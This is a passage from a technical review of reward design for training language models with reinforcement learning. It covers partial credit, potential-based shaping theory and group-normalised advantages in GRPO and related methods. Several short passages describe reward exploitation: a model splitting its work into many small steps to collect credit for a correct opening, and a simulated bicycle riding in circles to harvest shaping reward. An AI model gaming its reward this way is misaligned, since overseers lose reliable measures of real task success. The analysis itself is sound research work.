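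The model trained on the share of correct steps solved 63.73% of the 1,319 test problems, against 53.75% for the model trained on final answers. Palandye and colleagues also tried three mixtures:

| Weight on share of correct steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.73% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.40% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75% |

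A ten-point gap supports using partial credit to train a very small model. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the 10% mixture did worse than the pure binary reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but the difference could also come from run-to-run variation of several points.

It is also unclear why accuracy improved. On a sample of 45 test questions, the model trained on correct steps got 64% of its steps right, compared with 77% for the model trained on final answers and 79% for the untrained model. Its reasoning also scored lower for logical validity, at 0.22 against 0.40. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the improvement as coming with more valid steps.

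Giving more weight to the process reward doesn't always help. *SCRIBE* (2026) tested four weights for it on a four-billion-parameter model. A weight of 0.3 gave the best results, with 63.3% accuracy on the 2025 AIME, compared with 51.7% at 0.1 and 33.4% at 0.7.

### Rewarding the correct start of a failed solution

Liu and colleagues directly compared grading steps with locating errors. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a process reward model only to find the first error. The policy numbers its steps, the process reward model scores them, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. In a failed solution, tokens before the first error get a reward of 0.5 and the rest get 0. In a successful solution, every token gets 1. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

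Suppose one rollout in a group of four succeeds, and each of the three failures has a rewarded opening that covers 40% of its tokens. The average value in each failure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the group's mean is (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4. A graded reward could use the same information by giving each failure a single score of 0.2. The advantages would be:

| Reward | Successful rollout | Correct opening of a failure | Rest of a failure |
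|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Graded | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| VPPO | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The graded reward softens the penalty on the whole failed response, whereas VPPO makes the correct opening more probable and penalises the rest more heavily. If all four rollouts failed with openings of this length, the binary scores would be equal and so would the graded ones, so neither reward would provide a signal. VPPO would still give the openings 0.3 and the rest of each response −0.2.

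Liu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems with a binary reward, with VPPO and with two graded rewards. One graded reward blended the average step score with the correctness of the final answer. The other based a failed solution's score on the share of its steps that came before the first error. The figures are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Binary | Graded: average step score | Graded: share of correct steps | VPPO |
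|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

The graded rewards did worse than the binary one in five of six comparisons, even though they used extra information about the steps. VPPO had the highest average score for every model, 1.4 to 1.9 points above the binary reward. For the 8B model, it also raised pass@128 on two years of AIME problems from 53.3% to 59.9%. In these runs, step-level information helped consistently only when the trainer applied it to the steps it described.

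Liu and colleagues also prove that the advantage can be very large in principle. They consider a simplified problem where a solution takes H steps and few paths are correct. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2^H / H with a binary reward, but no faster than H with their reward. Like the calculation for tasks with many parts, this result applies when successes are rare. It also assumes that the trainer knows where the errors are.

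The policy can also exploit credit assigned to specific parts of a response. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the entire correct opening, the model learned to split its work into many small numbered steps. This moved material out of the step that contained the error and into correct, rewarded steps. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving the last part of each opening unrewarded.

Credit can be assigned to individual tokens without graded scores or a process reward model. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct final answers, with a penalty for excessive length, and spread each rollout's advantage unevenly over its tokens. In a rollout with a positive advantage, tokens where the model's top two choices were almost equally probable got up to four times the weight of tokens with a clear favourite.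 Across five training runs of a two-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.95%, compared with 29.40% for ordinary GRPO. The models trained this way also wrote answers two to three times as long, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the extra length from that of the redistributed credit.

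## What reward-shaping theory guarantees and what it does not

The claim that rewarding partial success makes full success more frequent is older than language models. In *reward shaping*, the designer adds rewards for progress to the reward for finishing the task. Researchers have known since 1999 that extra rewards of a certain form never change which policy is best, but a graded score for a finished response doesn't have that form.

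### Rewards for progress

*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren et al., 2019) traces shaping to animal training and the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A trainer who wants a pigeon to turn in a full circle first rewards any slight turn, then only larger ones. Robotics researchers borrowed the idea in the 1990s, but they often fixed the extra rewards before training began, so the learner could keep collecting the reward for a slight turn forever.

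In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on half of each circle and received no penalty on the other half.

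In a lecture on shaping, Klassen (2016) uses an example with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right, so that a move right earns 2 and a move left still loses 1. Stepping right and then left earns 1 point and returns the program to where it started. With no time limit, the program can earn more by repeating these two moves indefinitely than by going to the goal.

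### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a solution in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 1, the extra reward equals the change in potential, so moving back removes exactly the extra reward that moving forward added. In Klassen's example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move right still earns 2 points, but a move left now loses 4. Stepping right and then left loses 2 points in total, the same as with no shaping.

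The theorem states that every policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and vice versa. The proof for tasks that end is short, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. Suppose an episode (one attempt at the task) passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. After discounting, the extra rewards are:

First step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

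Second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next. Only two terms survive when all N steps are added up:

total extra reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the starting state, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the policy does. If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards change every policy's average total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. If the episode never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

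Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that this form is necessary, in that any extra reward without it will make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who knows nothing about the task can therefore rely only on potentials (or on multiplying all rewards by a positive number). In a particular task, other extra rewards may be harmless. For example, if the best policy beats every alternative by 5 points, a bonus of at most 1 point can't change which policy is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that harmless rewards of other forms exist in every non-trivial environment.

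### The potential must be zero at the end

The condition on the final state matters when a task can end in more than one way. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, where the first earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of zero. With γ = 1, shaping makes the first ending worth 1,000 in total and the second 110, so the best policy switches to the ending that earns no reward. The same switch happens for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1), so only severe discounting prevents it.

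Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because it ran out of time. The final step then subtracts whatever potential the learner has built up. If the same state occurs in the middle of another episode, it can keep its usual potential.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies this rule to feedback from an unreliable judge. The judge, a small model, compares pairs of images from a simulated robot task and chooses the one that looks closer to the goal. A second network turns these choices into potentials between 0 and 0.9, and every final state gets a potential of 0. The judge's mistakes can slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best, as they could if its grades were used as the reward itself.

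The guarantee is easy to lose. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) examined a published method that learned its potential during training and was supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. They found an error in the proof and showed that bad advice could leave the learner with a worse policy. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative gives the advice full weight at the start of training and gradually reduces the weight to zero, so the learner finishes training on the original reward alone.

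### Shaping as a starting guess

The theorem concerns which policy is best and does not cover how quickly a learner finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains what potentials do during learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but has Φ(s) added to all its initial estimates for state s. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on differences between the estimates for a state.

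A potential therefore works like a starting guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is the highest average reward obtainable from that state. Zou and colleagues show that with this potential, the best action in any state earns an average of zero after shaping, and every other action earns less. The learner could then judge each action without waiting for the outcome. That would solve credit assignment, but a designer who knew the ideal potential would already know most of what the learner has to find out.

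Even the ideal potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a 25-by-25 grid where the task was to get from one corner to the opposite one. A learner whose initial estimates were all zero converged quickly, but learners whose estimates all started at 1, or all at −1, still hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

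### Potentials in language-model training

To apply the theorem to a language model, we can treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state and each new token as an action. We set γ = 1 so that a response's score isn't discounted for length. The extra rewards for a whole response then add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If the potential is zero at the end, this total is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt.

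GRPO and RLOO cancel this constant. If the prompt has a potential of 0.3, the earlier group of four rollouts with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 has shaped scores of −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The mean also falls by 0.3 and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage is unchanged. The shaping rewards therefore have no effect if the trainer adds them into one score per response.

The trainer could instead give each token the sum of the rewards from that point onwards. For a token chosen in state s, this sum is the final score minus Φ(s). The potential Φ(s) depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make individual updates either more or less noisy.

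The current policy's expected score, given the text so far, is a good potential for reducing noise, and PPO's value network already estimates it. A poor potential adds noise. Suppose every rollout for a prompt fails and scores 0. Without a potential or any other baseline, the update is exactly zero. With a potential of 0.5 before every token, each token gets a return of −0.5, so the update makes whatever the model wrote less probable. Individual updates still change the weights, although these changes average to zero over many rollouts.

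In the earlier task with two parts, A and B, half credit for each part made the gradient on A 50 times larger than with a binary reward when the policy got B right only 1% of the time. A potential can't produce this increase. Suppose the model writes A first, and the potential rises from 0 to 0.5 if A is correct, then returns to 0 at the end of the response. The shaping adds 0.5 to the reward when the model completes A correctly and subtracts it by the end, so the total reward credited to A's tokens is just the final score. The expected gradient on A is therefore the same as with a binary reward, however rare success is.

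### A graded score changes the objective

Half credit makes the gradient larger because the model keeps the credit when the response ends. Suppose that a full success scores 1 under both rewards, and a failure scores 0 under the binary reward and its partial credit under the graded one. Then for any policy,

average graded score = success rate + average partial credit

Grześ's formula gives the same result if the partial credit is treated as the potential of the final state. Each finished response is a different final state, and some have more partial credit than others, which is the case the theorem excludes. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee but also remove the partial credit.

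Suppose a programming problem has ten tests. A simple program always passes six and is too slow for the other four. A more ambitious program passes all ten if the model writes it correctly, which happens half the time, and otherwise crashes on every test.

| Strategy | Success rate | Average graded score | Average binary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ambitious program | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

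Suppose the policy tries the ambitious program with probability q and the simple one otherwise. Its average graded score is 0.6 − 0.1q and its average binary score is 0.5q, so training on the graded score pushes q towards 0 and training on the binary score pushes it towards 1. A policy that starts at q = 0.5 has a success rate of 25%. Training on the graded score would reduce that rate to zero while raising the average training score from 0.55 to 0.6.

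A graded reward that favors a program passing six of ten tests is appropriate if the designer really values that program at 0.6 of a perfect one, but it is a mistake if the user needs a program that works.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a sparse, one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score highest, even though a learner can't collect it repeatedly. Preventing the repeated collection seen in the bicycle example therefore isn't enough to preserve the best policy.

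### When both rewards have the same best policy

The conflict in the example depends on the ambitious program failing half the time. If the model could learn to write it correctly every time, that strategy would score 1 under both rewards, and any strategy that sometimes failed would score lower, as long as every failure scores less than 1. For a single prompt with a consistent checker, a policy that always succeeds exists whenever a correct response exists, because the policy can write that response every time. The two rewards therefore have the same best policies if the model can learn to succeed reliably on every prompt.

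Real models often can't, because one set of weights has to handle thousands of prompts, and the model may be unable to tell which of two algorithms a new problem needs. If the model uses a search engine or another outside tool, the results may also vary between attempts.

The possible loss depends on how much credit a failure can earn. Let p be the highest success rate that any available policy can reach, and let c be the most that a failed response can score. A policy with success rate s has an average graded score of at most s + c(1 − s). The most successful policy scores at least p, so the policy with the best graded score must do at least as well. Rearranging gives

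s ≥ (p − c) / (1 − c)

If the highest possible success rate is 90% and failures earn at most 0.2, the policy with the best graded score succeeds at least 87.5% of the time. If failures can earn up to 0.6, the minimum falls to 75%. In the programming example, p is 0.5 and c is 0.6, so the right-hand side is negative and the formula gives no useful minimum.

The best policy also stays the same if every policy earns the same average partial credit, or if the most successful policy also earns the most partial credit. The task with two independent parts meets neither condition, because a policy that always gets both parts right never fails and so earns no partial credit. That policy still has the highest possible average under both rewards, because its full successes are worth more than any partial credit it gives up. Even when the best policy stays the same, middling rewards can slow the model's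 progress towards it.

### What theory predicts about speed

Many reward functions have the same best policy, but some lead to faster learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Littman and co-authors, 2022) recommends rewards that make the best action clearly better than the alternatives and that don't require the learner to look far ahead.

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define the *reward horizon* as roughly the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. They analyse a simple algorithm that tries every course of action within the horizon. Its learning time depends on the number of states a good policy is likely to visit, rather than the much larger total number in the task, and grows exponentially with the horizon. With two possible actions at each step and no randomness, there are 32 sequences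 of five actions and about a million sequences of 20. Extra rewards can speed up learning by giving accurate feedback sooner.

A graded score for a whole response doesn't shorten the horizon, because it arrives at the same moment as a binary one. It can still make good strategies easier to identify. For two strategies with average scores μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, Laud and DeJong show that the number of attempts needed to tell which is better is proportional to

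(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

Suppose that one strategy always gets part A right, another never does, and both get part B right 1% of the time. With a binary reward, the average rewards are 0.01 and 0, and by the formula, identifying the better strategy with 95% confidence takes about 270 attempts with each. With half credit for each part, the averages are 0.505 and 0.005, and one attempt with each identifies the better strategy about 99% of the time.

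The same formula applies when the wrong strategy has the higher average graded reward. More attempts at the simple and ambitious programs would then only make the trainer more confident in the simple one.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that certain shaped rewards reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. The method combines these rewards with bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, and the learner still reaches the same performance in the long run. The result depends on how the algorithm uses the shaped reward, so it doesn't imply that replacing a binary score with a graded one in GRPO will help.

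Experiments also show that preserving the best policy does not guarantee faster learning. Forbes and colleagues tested several methods that preserve the best policy on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very rare. They started with a common exploration bonus, which rewards the program for reaching unfamiliar situations but can change the best policy. Three existing methods adjusted the bonus to remove that risk, but none did better than the unadjusted bonus.

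Wang and colleagues found that rewards with no theoretical guarantee greatly improved results in one small grid-world puzzle but not in another. A language model wrote the reward functions, then revised them after short training runs. In the first puzzle, the program must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time when rewarded only for reaching the goal, and 97.6% of the time with the revised rewards. In the second, it must cross a gap in a stretch of lava. Its success rate was 64.4% without extra rewards, 38.2% with the language model's first attempt at them and 54.4% after revision. The lava results varied widely across ten runs, but they show no sign that the extra rewards helped.

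### Hindsight relabelling in robotics

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced a way for robots to learn from failures without partial credit. Suppose a robot arm is meant to push a puck to one spot but pushes it to another. The trainer stores the attempt twice, once with the intended goal and once with the spot the puck reached as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, so the arm learns how to reach that spot even though the reward is binary.

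With this method, a robotic arm learned to push and slide objects to given positions and to pick them up and place them. The same learning algorithms failed at these tasks without it. The policy for picking up and placing objects also worked on a physical robot with no further training.

A follow-up, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), compared binary rewards with shaped rewards based on the distance to the goal on four simulated tasks with a robotic arm. With hindsight relabelling, which lets the algorithm learn from failed attempts, binary rewards worked best, although the algorithm could also learn from the distance-based ones. Without relabelling, the distance-based rewards were usually easier to learn from.

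The 2018 paper gives two likely reasons why binary rewards did better with relabelling. First, the algorithm trains a second network to predict future reward, and that network can tell success from failure more easily than it can predict exact distances. GRPO and RLOO have no such network, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Second, a distance-based reward pushes the policy towards one way of reaching the goal, which may not work. A graded score for a program can do the same if it gives one approach more credit than another before either fully succeeds.

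## What graded scores do when responses are compared within a group

GRPO and RLOO learn by comparing the scores of responses in a group, so they make no update when every response gets the same score. With a binary reward, this happens to most groups on hard prompts. Partial credit can make the scores differ, which is the practical reason developers most often give for using graded rewards. However, the comparison within the group also determines how strongly the trainer reinforces a response that earns partial credit, and the trainer sometimes reinforces the wrong response.

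### How often groups are uniform

With a binary reward, a group is uniform if every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds. If each of G independent rollouts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a uniform group is

(1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ

At a success rate of 1%, each rollout fails with probability 0.99. The chance that 16 in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 16 times, or about 85%. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training models for long tasks, gives this figure and 53% for groups of 64. The formula gives these shares of uniform groups for other success rates:

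| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |

In the last row, nearly all the uniform groups consist of successes. Partial credit can't help in those groups, because every full success gets the same top score. Raising the value of a success doesn't help either. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) used a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, and still reported that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

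These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) points out that the share measured in training is an average over prompts with different success rates. A model that always solves 6% of its prompts and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 6%, but all its groups are uniform. If it instead had a 6% chance of solving each prompt, only 61% of its groups of eight would be uniform.

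Groups that contain both successes and failures vary in how much training signal they provide. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one success and one failure that the trainer can compare. A group of eight responses has 16 such pairs if four succeed, but only seven if one does. With a single success, the positive part of the update also depends on that one response, including any irrelevant features. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that this makes the update noisy.

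### Partial credit and its alternatives

Suppose 1% of rollouts fully succeed and one failure in ten earns partial credit of 0.2. The partial credit reduces the share of groups of 16 in which every rollout gets the same score from 85% to 16%. This reduction depends on failures earning different scores. The share is 72% if only one failure in a hundred earns the credit, and 85% again if every failure does.

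*AMDKernelVault* (2026) trained a model to write programs for AMD's graphics processors. It reports that giving credit for compiling raised the usable share of the gradient from near zero to about 44%. This figure measures how often the model receives a signal, and a more frequent signal does not necessarily lead to more working programs. Later programming experiments test whether it does.

The simplest alternative is a larger group. At a 1% success rate, a group needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs 693. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the success rate.

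DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, instead discards uniform groups, which would contribute nothing, and samples replacements so that every group in the batch produces an update. According to *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025), this uses samples more efficiently but slows training. With groups of 16 and a 1% success rate, the trainer has to sample about 108 rollouts for each group it keeps. The model also learns nothing from prompts on which it always fails.

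The trainer can also keep trying the same prompt. In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check. If every proof in a group failed, they sampled another group for the same problem, up to a fixed limit. With this change alone, their model solved 36 of 644 university competition problems, up from 25 before training. In a separate comparison, ordinary GRPO with a binary reward solved 27, but that run used a different mix of training problems and no extra sampling.

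Easier prompts make successes more common from the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows that when success is rare, the chance that a group is mixed, with both successes and failures, is roughly G × p, where G is the group size and p is the success rate. Increasing the success rate from 1% to 2% therefore raises the share of mixed groups of 16 from 15% to 28%. *DRIFT* (2026) treats prompts with success rates between 20% and 80% as reliable sources of signal for groups of eight, and at least 83% of those groups are mixed.

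A hint can make a hard prompt easier. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) compares sampling more responses with a hint to sampling more without one after a whole group has failed. For the same number of extra attempts, the hint makes at least one success more likely only if it raises the success rate. Even then, the model still has to learn to succeed without the hint.

All these alternatives need at least one full success before the model can learn from a prompt. Partial credit produces an update from failures alone, which is useful if the higher-scoring failures lead towards success and harmful if they don't.

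### A score of 0.2 can count as much as a score of 1

In some groups, the size of the partial credit has no effect on the advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the best rollout in the earlier group of four scores 0.2 instead of 1, its distance from the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.15, and the standard deviation falls from about 0.433 to 0.087. Both shrink to a fifth of their earlier values, so the rollout's advantage is still about 1.73.

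| Scores | GRPO, best rollout | GRPO, the others | RLOO, best rollout | RLOO, the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and RLOO doesn't. Suppose two groups are identical except that the responses scoring 1 in the first score 0.2 in the second, and all other responses score 0. RLOO's update for the second group is a fifth of the size of its update for the first, while GRPO's updates are the same size. With GRPO, lowering partial credit from 0.2 to 0.02 therefore changes nothing in the second group.

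The size of the partial credit matters when a group has at least three different scores. With scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, the partial success gets a GRPO advantage of −0.24. If its score were 0.9 instead, its advantage would be 0.89, not far below the 1.10 for the full success.

On hard prompts, most groups contain no full success. In the earlier example, where 1% of rollouts succeed and one failure in ten earns 0.2, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a full success, and another 69% contain partial credit but no success. GRPO scales the advantages in each of these groups to the same overall spread, so the trainer reinforces partial credit at full strength in the groups where it is the best result. Those groups are nearly five times as common as groups with a full success.

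Dividing by the group's standard deviation also strengthens the signal from rare successes, so turning it off has a drawback. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87 from GRPO, which divides, but only 1 from RLOO, which doesn't. Standardising the total score inevitably amplifies small differences in graded scores along with rare successes.

### When GRPO reinforces a failure

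A graded reward can also give a failed response a positive advantage. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of solutions, usually one correct and one incorrect. The model rated its confidence in each solution as −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depended on how much higher it rated the correct one:

| Rating of the correct solution minus the other | Reward |
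|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1.0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1.0 |
| −3 or −4 | −2.0 |

In one case, the model rated the correct solution −1 and the incorrect one 1, for a reward of −1. The group's mean was −1.125, as it would be if seven responses scored −1 and one scored −2. The wrong judgment therefore had an advantage of +0.125, and the update made it more probable. In a batch from early in training, 18% of rollouts failed but had positive advantages.

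When every response in a group fails but their graded scores differ, at least one failure gets a positive advantage, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero. This can't happen with a binary reward, since a failure never scores above its group's mean. Partial credit depends on this effect to teach the model before its first success. The same effect occurs when a model declines to answer in a group of wrong answers and the reward ranks declining above being wrong.

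Garg and colleagues prevent it by setting a minimum for the baseline:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean)

The threshold is 0, so the group with a mean of −1.125 gets a baseline of 0 instead. The seven better failures then get −1 and the worst gets −2. Once a group's mean rises above 0, the mean is the baseline as before, and correct responses are scored relative to one another. The share of samples that used the group's mean rose from about 30% early in training to 80% later.

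The repair makes every failure's advantage negative, but it may not change the average direction of learning. While the group's mean stays below the threshold, the baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose a policy can write only two responses, which score −1 and −2. Every update now makes the sampled response less probable, but the penalty is twice as large for the response scoring −2. On average, the response scoring −1 still becomes more probable. The repair does change the noise in individual updates and how quickly the policy settles on responses it has already tried.

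Garg and colleagues trained separate models to judge programs and mathematical solutions, then tested each on both subjects. The figures are average accuracies over 16 samples per question:

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | With minimum baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
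| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The repaired version did worse on the subject it was trained on and slightly better on the other. The test sets had only 196 programming questions and 157 mathematics questions, so a difference of 1.5 points amounts to two or three questions. This is weak evidence that reinforcing better failures does much harm, at least on this task. Both methods discarded uniform groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether those groups could provide a useful signal with the minimum baseline.

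### When GRPO discourages a correct response

The reverse problem arises when a reward adds other qualities to correctness. Yan and colleagues gave each proof 1 if it was correct and −1 if not, plus two scores between −1 and 1 for being short and avoiding repetition. Suppose one proof in a group of four is correct but long and repetitive, while the other three are short and wrong:

| Proof | Correctness | Length | Repetition | Total |
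|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Each wrong proof | −1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The mean total is 0.35. The correct proof is 0.75 below the mean and each wrong proof is 0.25 above it, so GRPO makes the correct proof less probable and the wrong ones more probable. Yan and colleagues show that at least one correct proof must get a negative advantage whenever the correct proofs have a lower average total than the whole group. A correct proof can also get a negative advantage when the others score well.

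In their solution, the checker determines the sign of the advantage and the other scores determine its size. They first rescale the other scores within the group so that the worst response has S = 0 and the best has S = 1. A correct proof then gets an advantage of S, and a wrong one gets −(1 − S). They apply this rule only when the success rate on the problem is below a threshold, and use ordinary GRPO above it.

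Under this formula, a correct proof never gets a negative advantage, but one with the worst style gets an advantage of zero. In the example above, the correct proof has S = 0 and the wrong ones have S = 1, so every advantage is zero. The formula therefore prevents the harmful update but does not reinforce the correct proof.

Yan and colleagues compared the three rewards on an eight-billion-parameter model, averaging over ten training runs:

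| Training | School olympiad problems solved | Harder olympiad problems solved, of 360 | University competition problems solved, of 644 | Average tokens on the harder olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 | 28,693 |
| GRPO, total score | 83.2% | 59 | 24 | 14,906 |
| Sign set by correctness | 85.3% | 62 | 31 | 15,632 |

Adding the scores together made the proofs shorter but reduced the number of correct ones. Letting correctness set the sign more than made up for that loss. It kept nearly all the reduction in length on the harder olympiad problems, but less than half of it on the other two sets. The comparison isn't perfectly matched because each method used the mix of training problems that suited it best, with 30% hard problems for the repaired version and 20% for the others.

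### Normalising each component separately

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) addresses a different weakness of composite rewards. According to Patel and colleagues, GRPO adds the reward components together before comparing rollouts, which can hide differences between the rollouts. GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each component and then adds the advantages.

Suppose a group has two rollouts, and the reward gives one point for correctness and one for format. If the better rollout earns only the correctness point, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1. If it earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO still gives −1 and 1. GDPO gives −1 and 1 in the first case but −2 and 2 in the second, so the update is stronger when one rollout is better in both respects.

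GDPO doesn't raise the total for the long but correct proof, which is −1.73, the same as with GRPO. The proof gets 1.73 for correctness, −1.73 for length and −1.73 for repetition.

Normalising each component can also exaggerate trivial differences. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct, but its length score is 0.80 and the others score 0.81. GRPO adds the scores before normalising, so the correct response gets a normalised score of 1.73. GDPO normalises each component first, so the same response gets 1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for length, which add up to zero. To avoid this, the designer has to give correctness more weight after normalisation.

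If the reward is a single graded score, GDPO is identical to GRPO, so it can't prevent a partial score of 0.2 from counting as much as a full success.

### Splitting a scale into thresholds

Patel and colleagues' proposed method, ODRPO, can distinguish those cases. It turns a graded score into pass-or-fail questions, one for each level, such as "Did the response score at least 2?" and "Did it score at least 3?" The trainer calculates GRPO advantages for each question and adds them up.

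A scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 has five thresholds above zero. In a group with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, the best rollout passes one threshold that the others fail, so its advantage is 1.73. In a group with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best rollout passes all five, so its advantage is 8.66. The method still amplifies rare successes, but it gives a full success five times the advantage of a score of 0.2.

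Patel and colleagues designed ODRPO mainly for judges that grade inconsistently. On their scale from 1 to 10, repeated grades of the same response had a standard deviation of up to about 4.5. Suppose four responses deserve 6, 6, 7 and 7. GRPO gives them advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. If the judge mistakenly gives the first response a 1, the mean falls and the second response's advantage rises from −1 to 0.30, so the trainer reinforces a response it would otherwise have discouraged.

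ODRPO handles the mistaken scores of 1, 6, 7 and 7 as follows:

1. At thresholds 2 to 6, only the first response fails. It gets −1.73 each time, and the others get 0.58.
2. At threshold 7, the first two responses fail and get −1, while the last two get 1.
3. All four responses give the same answer at every other threshold, so those thresholds contribute nothing.
4. The totals are −9.66, 1.89, 3.89 and 3.89.

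The second response's advantage is still positive, so splitting the scale isn't enough to contain this error. Patel and colleagues also tested a version that gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median score. With those weights, the second response's advantage is negative again.

They trained two models with a judge's grades, using eight rollouts per group. The figures are average scores out of 100 on three benchmarks, covering factual accuracy, general helpfulness and instruction following:

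| Model | GRPO | ODRPO with median weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.2 | 44.9 |

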